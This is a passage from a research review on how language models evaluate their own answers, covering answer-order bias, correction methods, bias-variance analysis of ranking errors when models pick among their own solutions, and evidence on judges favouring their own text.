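| 16-bit, one order | 1.00 | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| 4-bit, four orders | 1.06 | 47.8% | 66.8% |
| 6-bit, two orders | 0.78 | 53.6% | 70.6% |
| 6-bit, four orders | 1.56 | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| 16-bit, four orders | 4.00 | 54.8% | 71.2% |

The best use of a moderate budget was to reduce the weights to 6 bits, which did not lower accuracy, and use the savings for up to four answer orders. Below 6 bits, extra orders could not make up for the lost accuracy within the same budget. With 3-bit weights, four orders raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy only from 25.4% to 26.0%, because almost no knowledge of the answers remained in the model.

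The second order brought most of the benefit. With 16-bit weights, it added 3.5 of the 5.3 points that the smaller model gained from four orders, and 3.2 of the 3.8 points that the larger model gained.

These results come from two small models and a simple simulated form of rounding, and the study did not measure running time. Its measure of overhead also assumes that every order needs a separate pass. A computer that processes all four orders together reads the weights only once, so the extra orders add nothing by this measure.

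Averaging across orders can make a model's answers more consistent without making them correct. Khan and colleagues cite Ok and colleagues' finding that averaging can settle on the same wrong option. This explains why consistently wrong answers rose by more than accuracy did in the comparison with PriDe. In about nine out of ten of the new consistently wrong answers, the wrong option had already been the model's most common choice across the orders. Khan and colleagues' models were also often wrong in both orders when their two answers differed (34% of the time for the smaller model and 25% for the larger one).

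### Which corrections suit a model's own answers?

Some of these methods need the probability of each letter, which the company hosting a model may not provide. OpenAI did not provide it for GPT-3.5-turbo in 2023, so Zheng and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 100 sampled answers per prompt. The extra sampling removes much of PriDe's advantage in compute. Also, an option that never appears in the samples gets an estimated probability of zero, which has no logarithm.

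| Correction | Calls with four options | Needs token probabilities? | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap and keep agreed verdicts | 2 per pair | No | Own and other models' answers |
| All rotations | 4 | Only to average probabilities | Benchmark options |
| All orders | 24 | Only to average probabilities | Own answers and benchmark options |
| PriDe | About 1.15 on average | Yes, or many samples | Benchmark options and judging benchmarks |
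| CalibraEval | 3 per pair while fitting, then 1 | Yes | Judging benchmarks |
| SCOPE | 1, after thousands of empty prompts | No | Benchmark options |

When probabilities are unavailable, agreement between orders can serve as a confidence score. In Khan and colleagues' 16-bit models, the share of four orders that gave the final answer worked almost as well as the averaged probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.705 for the smaller model and 0.795 for the larger one, compared with 0.721 and 0.796 for the probabilities.

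There is little evidence on how well corrections work when a model judges its own answers. Ren and colleagues averaged PaLM 2's choices over every order of its own answers, which raised accuracy by about half a point. Guan and Du had GPT-5-mini choose among its own solutions in a tournament, which reached 64.7% on AIME, compared with 57.3% when the model approved solutions individually and 53.3% for the most common answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did best with the tournament. But every tournament, including the simplified ones, used swapping, so the results don't show how much swapping contributed. Buvanesh and colleagues' results likewise don't show how much random regrouping contributed. Moving an answer to the user's turn corrects ownership bias rather than position bias.

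Correcting for order may also be unnecessary for some recent models. Ok and colleagues asked three closed GPT models the same MMLU questions again, with the options either unchanged or rotated. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.7% of its answers when the options stayed in place and 1.6% after a rotation. GPT-5.6 Terra changed 6.2% and 6.7%, and GPT-6 Luna changed 16.8% and 21.0%. Only GPT-6 Luna clearly changed its answers more often after a rotation. For the other two, asking several times in one order might work as well as rotating, at least on exam questions.

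P(True) would take less compute to correct than most self-evaluation methods, because it has only two verdicts. If the preference for "(A) True" is about the same for every answer, a system could measure it by swapping the order of the verdicts for a small sample of answers, then subtract it from the log-odds of the rest, using little more than one call per answer. If the preference varies with the answer, as GPT-5-mini's did with the solutions it read, the system would have to evaluate every answer in both orders, which takes two calls per answer.

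## What errors remain when order is controlled?

Much of the error in self-evaluation remains after researchers control for order. The most detailed measurements come from Buvanesh and colleagues, who in November 2026 had models rate their own solutions many times in newly shuffled groups. The ratings became more consistent with repetition, but the models kept rating some wrong solutions above right ones.

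### Rating 128 solutions to one problem

Buvanesh and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, on competition mathematics (HMMT), programming problems (LiveCodeBench) and puzzles (Reasoning Gym). Each model wrote 128 solutions to every problem and then had to find a correct one among them. Their method, SCORPIO, has four steps.

1. Shuffle the solutions and divide them into groups of four.
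2. Show the model one group at a time, and ask it to compare the four solutions and rate each from 1 to 10.
3. Repeat with a new shuffle, and average each solution's ratings over all the rounds.
4. Submit the solution with the highest average.

A round takes 32 model calls, compared with 128 for rating every solution alone.

They also measured how well the ratings separated right solutions from wrong ones. For each problem, they paired every wrong solution with every right one. The ranking error is the share of these pairs in which the wrong solution's rating is at least as high as the right one's. For a single problem, this is 1 minus AUROC, except that a tie counts as a whole error instead of half, so a model that rated every solution 10 would have a ranking error of 1.

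### Splitting the error into bias and variance

Take one pair, and let Z be 1 when the model misranks it and 0 when it doesn't. If the model repeats the whole rating procedure many times, Z averages p, the probability of misranking the pair. The ideal value is 0, so the squared bias is (p − 0)², or p². The variance of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is p(1 − p). Adding the two gives back the error:

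p² + p(1 − p) = p

| Probability of misranking (p) | Squared bias (p²) | Variance (p(1 − p)) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

When the probability of error is 0.5, the model is choosing at random, and the error divides equally between bias and variance. At 0.9, the model makes the same mistake nearly every time, and bias accounts for 90% of the error. The variance is the same at 0.1 and 0.9 because it depends only on how consistent the model is.

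"Bias" here means any systematic misranking, so it is much broader than position bias. It includes misrankings caused by a false belief about mathematics or by a habit of giving every plausible solution a 10. Even the coin toss contributes 0.25 to squared bias, although it favours neither solution.

Averaging more ratings makes a pair less likely to be misranked only if the right solution tends to get the higher rating. Suppose its ratings are one point higher on average than the wrong solution's, and the difference varies between rounds with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the variation follows a bell curve, one round misranks the pair 31% of the time. The average of 16 rounds varies a quarter as much and misranks the pair 2% of the time. If the wrong solution's ratings are one point higher instead, averaging 16 rounds raises the chance of misranking from 69% to 98%. The average error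 rate across these two pairs stays at 50%, but almost all of the error is now systematic.

### What repetition leaves behind

Buvanesh and colleagues found that squared bias fell at first and then levelled off, while variance kept falling. Between 10 and 20 rounds, squared bias changed by at most 8%, and variance dropped by 19% to 28%. After 20 rounds, bias accounted for 66% to 87% of the ranking error, depending on the model and the task.

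They estimate that the share would reach 91% to 99% with unlimited rounds. This extrapolation assumes that variance continues along the curve that fitted the first 20 rounds and that squared bias stays at its round 20 level.

The errors also affected which solution the model submitted. On average over the two models and three tasks, at least one of the 128 solutions was right 14.3 percentage points more often than the submitted one. More rounds did not close this gap.

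Stronger models have the same problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, and then compared summaries of the attempts to choose one. The attempt it chose was correct about 9 percentage points less often than a perfect choice would have been. Better selection would therefore help even the best models. On a newer version of the same benchmark, making five attempts instead of one raised the chance of at least one success by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Claude Fable 5.1.

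### How much of the remaining bias could come from position?

SCORPIO's shuffling should remove most position effects from the bias term. This is an inference from the design, because Buvanesh and colleagues did not report ratings by slot.

Suppose the first solution in each group gets 2 extra points. Every solution comes first in about a quarter of the rounds, so every solution gains about half a point on average, and the ranking stays the same. Some solutions will come first more often by chance. After 20 rounds, this would typically shift the difference between two solutions' averages by about 0.3 points, which matters only when the averages are nearly equal. The shift would also appear mostly as variance between repetitions, because each repetition draws new shuffles.

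Shuffling would not remove a position preference that varies with the solution. A model might rate a long, wrong solution 10 when it comes first and 7 in the other three slots, for an average of 7.75. If it rates a short, right solution 7.5 in every slot, the wrong one wins on average, even though it scores lower in three of the four slots. More rounds of shuffling would make the model pick the wrong solution more consistently. Such preferences are plausible, since Davidson and colleagues found that longer answers strengthened models' preferences for certain positions.

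Two other facts suggest that position explains little of the remaining bias. The bias was higher when the models rated each solution alone than when they rated shuffled groups, so large systematic errors arise even without a list. The problems also had no answer options, so option order could not have caused the wrong solutions.

A direct test would show the model the same four solutions in all 24 orders. If a wrong solution beat a right one in every order, position could not be the cause.

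A different judge can avoid many of the errors. When GPT-OSS-20B rated Qwen3.5-4B's solutions, the ranking error fell from 0.17 to 0.07 on mathematics and from 0.23 to 0.13 on programming. The share of submitted solutions that were right rose from 67.6% to 75.0% in mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% in programming. The solutions and the shuffling method were the same, so the improvement came from the new judge being better at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

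Two judges can also make about the same number of mistakes but on different pairs. On the programming problems, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B had almost the same squared bias (0.17 and 0.18), but they disagreed on 13.9% of pairs. Only Gemma was right on 7.7% of all pairs, and only Qwen on 6.2%. Errors caused by each model's own misconceptions would produce this pattern, and so would a slot preference that varied with the solution.

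### Why comparison can outweigh the cost of order

Showing solutions together introduces an order, but it gave better results than showing them separately. On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than the strongest alternative's. On programming, the methods were about equally accurate.

Buvanesh and colleagues give an example from HMMT. The task is to find the smallest possible value of xyz, where x, y and z are positive numbers that satisfy three equations. The right answer is 1/576. Of GPT-OSS-20B's 128 solutions, 45 gave this answer and 67 gave 576, so a majority vote would have been wrong. The solutions that gave 576 relied on the assumption that all three numbers were greater than 1, which the problem doesn't require.

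The model then rated one of the wrong solutions 20 times alone and 20 times in groups of four. Alone, the solution scored 10 in 19 of the 20 ratings and averaged 9.95. In groups, it scored 1 or 2 in 17 of the 20 and averaged 2.60. In one of these groups, three solutions gave 576 and one gave 1/576. The model identified the disagreement, checked whether the numbers could be smaller than 1, and rated the three wrong solutions 1 and the right one 10.

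The disagreement between answers was probably the main evidence of the mistake. If the other three members of a group are drawn at random, at least one gives an answer other than 576 about 86% of the time, close to the 85% of ratings that were 1 or 2. Comparison would help less if every solution made the same mistake.

Group scoring also takes less compute, so a fixed compute budget allows more rounds. On programming tasks, however, scoring in groups of eight was more biased than scoring in smaller groups, possibly because comparing so many solutions at once is harder.

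Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, had already found a similar advantage for judging solutions in pairs. In their method, a model looks at two of its own solutions together and rates each from 1 to 10, and a tournament then matches solutions with similar records. A win counts for more when the gap between the two ratings is larger. The table shows how often the selected solution was correct.

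| Test | Model | Rated alone | Compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | GPT-OSS-20B | 66.1% | 73.3% |
| CodeContests (programming) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 39.4% | 46.1% |
| SWE-bench Lite (fixing real software bugs) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.3% | 33.3% |

On HMMT, GPT-OSS-20B gained 10.0 points and Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained 6.7. The tournament could use up to three comparisons per solution, but extra computation doesn't explain the whole advantage. When each method used 64 calls, including those that wrote the solutions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on programming with pairwise comparisons and 33% with separate ratings.

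Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of a common scale for separate ratings. On one programming problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave 12 of its 16 solutions a 10 and chose one that was too slow to pass. On another, it gave the only correct solution an 8 and a wrong one a 10, although the correct solution won every head-to-head comparison.

The two research groups disagree about how to choose pairs. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B scored 76.3% on LiveCodeBench with their tournament and 72.5% with random pairs, a difference of about five problems. Buvanesh and colleagues, using 128 solutions instead of 16, found that random pairs gave similar or lower ranking error than the tournament at high budgets. The tournament had lower bias on programming but more variance, probably because it pairs solutions that are hard to tell apart.

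Order could contribute to that variance, since it tends to matter most in close comparisons. The tournament favours pairs that the model has not yet compared, so it usually does not repeat a close comparison in the opposite order.

### Is choosing easier than answering?

The current results look better than those in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether models were better at choosing among their own answers than at answering. The researchers tested models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4-turbo on mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and general instructions. Each model sampled several answers to a question and then picked the one it judged best. The researchers compared that answer's score with the score of a random answer from the same set, which is equivalent to the model's ordinary performance.

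Choosing was significantly better in only two of the experiments, both on trivia, where Llama 2 70B gained 3.2 points and GPT-3.5-turbo gained 2.1. GPT-4-turbo gained between 0.2 and 1.7 points on the three tasks it was tested on. Some models did worse by choosing. For example, the chat version of Llama 2 70B fell from 42.5% to 36.6% on mathematics.

Jiang and colleagues presented the answers in random order and report that reordering them made little difference to the results. As in Ren and colleagues' test, stable totals do not rule out a strong position bias. Always picking the first of several random samples is no better or worse than ordinary answering, so position bias could explain why many models gained nothing, but it could not alone explain a loss.

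Some of the losses came from invalid replies, which did not name an answer. Jiang and colleagues gave these the score of the worst answer in the set. Llama 2 7B had the largest loss, 16.9 points on trivia, where 25.8% of its replies were invalid.

When the researchers made the alternatives easier by replacing wrong trivia answers with right answers to other questions, the models became much better at choosing answers than at producing them. This supports Kadavath and colleagues' explanation that models have trouble rejecting their own mistakes because they find them plausible.

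The 2024 conclusion no longer holds for the newer methods and models. On SWE-bench Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash's first attempt succeeded 26.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for the attempt it chose by comparing pairs. On the hardest LiveCodeBench problems, choosing this way raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 40.2% to 63.9%. These models can improve their results by choosing among their own attempts, but they still miss many of the correct ones.

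### Answers that are wrong in every order

Some errors remain because the model gives the same wrong answer in every order. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports a test of Qwen3-14B on MMLU. The table compares the results for questions where the most common answer stayed the same in every order with those for questions where it changed. Each cell shows average confidence, with accuracy in brackets.

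| Source of confidence | Answer changed with order | Same wrong answer in every order |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated | 84.8% (42.0%) | 88.9% (4.4%) |
| Probe of internal activations | 57.3% (42.0%) | 67.4% (4.4%) |
| Retrained on share of right samples | 51.4% (44.0%) | 65.2% (6.6%) |
| Retrained on probe scores | 62.2% (45.0%) | 69.4% (6.0%) |

Every source was more confident in the consistently wrong answers than in those that changed with order, even though the changeable ones were right at least six times as often. Consistency was misleading on these questions, so a system that trusted answers because they stayed the same after reordering would accept these mistakes.

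The model gets some questions wrong in almost every order, so averaging over orders can't correct them. On 83 of the 1,502 test questions, three retrained versions of the model had a combined accuracy below 5%. Those 83 questions produced about a third of the three versions' wrong answers.

The same study also measured confidence on trivia questions without answer options, so option order could not affect the results. Across all answers to questions from TriviaQA, the probe had an AUROC of 0.948. When the researchers compared only right and wrong answers to the same question, its AUROC fell to 0.743. On four sets of factual questions combined, the within-question AUROC was 0.650 for the probe, 0.637 for how often the model had given the answer, and 0.596 for the model's stated confidence.

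The probe could therefore identify which questions the model was likely to answer correctly, but was much worse at picking the right answer from several attempts. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as a majority vote. A confidence score with a high overall AUROC can be useful for deciding when to abstain without being useful for choosing among answers.

### Does a model favour its own text?

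Self-preference is another possible source of error that would remain even if order were perfectly controlled. It differs from ownership bias, which depends on whose turn of the conversation an answer appears in. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) made the best-known case for self-preference. In that study, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B compared their own summaries of news articles with summaries by the other models and by humans.

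One test for self-preference added the rates at which two judges chose their own summaries. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both preferred GPT-4's summary 70% of the time, GPT-4 would choose its own 70% of the time and GPT-3.5 would choose its own 30% of the time, for a total of 100%. The actual totals were above 100%, so the judges disagreed in a way that favoured their own work.

Panickssery and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the judge's probabilities. Reversing the order changed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%. Averaging stops order from favouring either author overall, but for Llama 2 it leaves almost only small differences in probability. When the researchers kept only choices that stayed the same in both orders, they still found self-preference, although the results varied more between the two sets of articles.

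Panickssery and colleagues argued that models favour their own summaries because they recognise them. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own work, self-preference changed roughly linearly with recognition. On one set of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference when the labels naming each summary's author were swapped. There was no clear effect on the other set or with Llama 2. Later studies by Davidson, Bai and their colleagues found little reliable self-recognition in models without such training.

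A judge may also choose its own text because that text is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter test, which measures how much more often a judge favours its own wrong answer than a wrong answer from another model of similar ability. Both cases involve questions that are hard for the judge, so ordinary confusion should affect them about equally. According to Żatuchin's review, only about half of the previously reported cases of self-preference held up under this kind of test.

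*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after adjusting for the quality of the selections and excluding two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad. Judges had appeared to score their own selections higher, but strong models' selections got high scores from most judges.

Żatuchin's own October 2026 analysis reached a similar result for the five models that chose between human-written and model-written descriptions. For each combination of writer and judge, he separated three influences: how much all judges liked the writer's text, how much the judge liked model-written text in general, and any extra preference when the writer and judge were the same model.

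The extra preference was 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films. Across all three, it was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. A test for chance reassigned which judge counted as each writer's "own" in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of them gave an effect at least as large. A true preference of 5 points would have shown up 97% of the time, so a large effect is unlikely, but one of 2 or 3 points could have gone undetected.

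All five models strongly preferred model-written text. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones between 77% and 95% of the time, whereas people chose them 36% of the time. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might behave differently.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) provides contrary evidence from medical answers. It compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the rank outside judges gave the same answer. On one set of questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. The effect remained after adjustments for position and for how generous each judge was. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the effect by about 8%, so seeing the names did not cause it.

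These findings may be consistent if judges favour claims they would make themselves. A model that would recommend a treatment when answering will also approve of it when judging, even without recognising its own text. This tendency would have less effect on a choice between two descriptions of the same product based on the same facts. Żatuchin makes a related point about an older experiment, in which models preferred background text they had written themselves by 14.8 points. Such text repeats claims the model would make anyway, so the experiment can't separate the effect of authorship from the effect of agreement.

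Self-preference is also unlikely to explain the ranking errors that Buvanesh and colleagues measured, because the model being tested had written all 128 solutions. An equal bonus for every solution could make a single answer's P(True) too high, but it would leave the ranking unchanged. A preference for familiar text could still affect the ranking if the model gave higher ratings to the solutions most typical of its own output, including its most typical mistakes.
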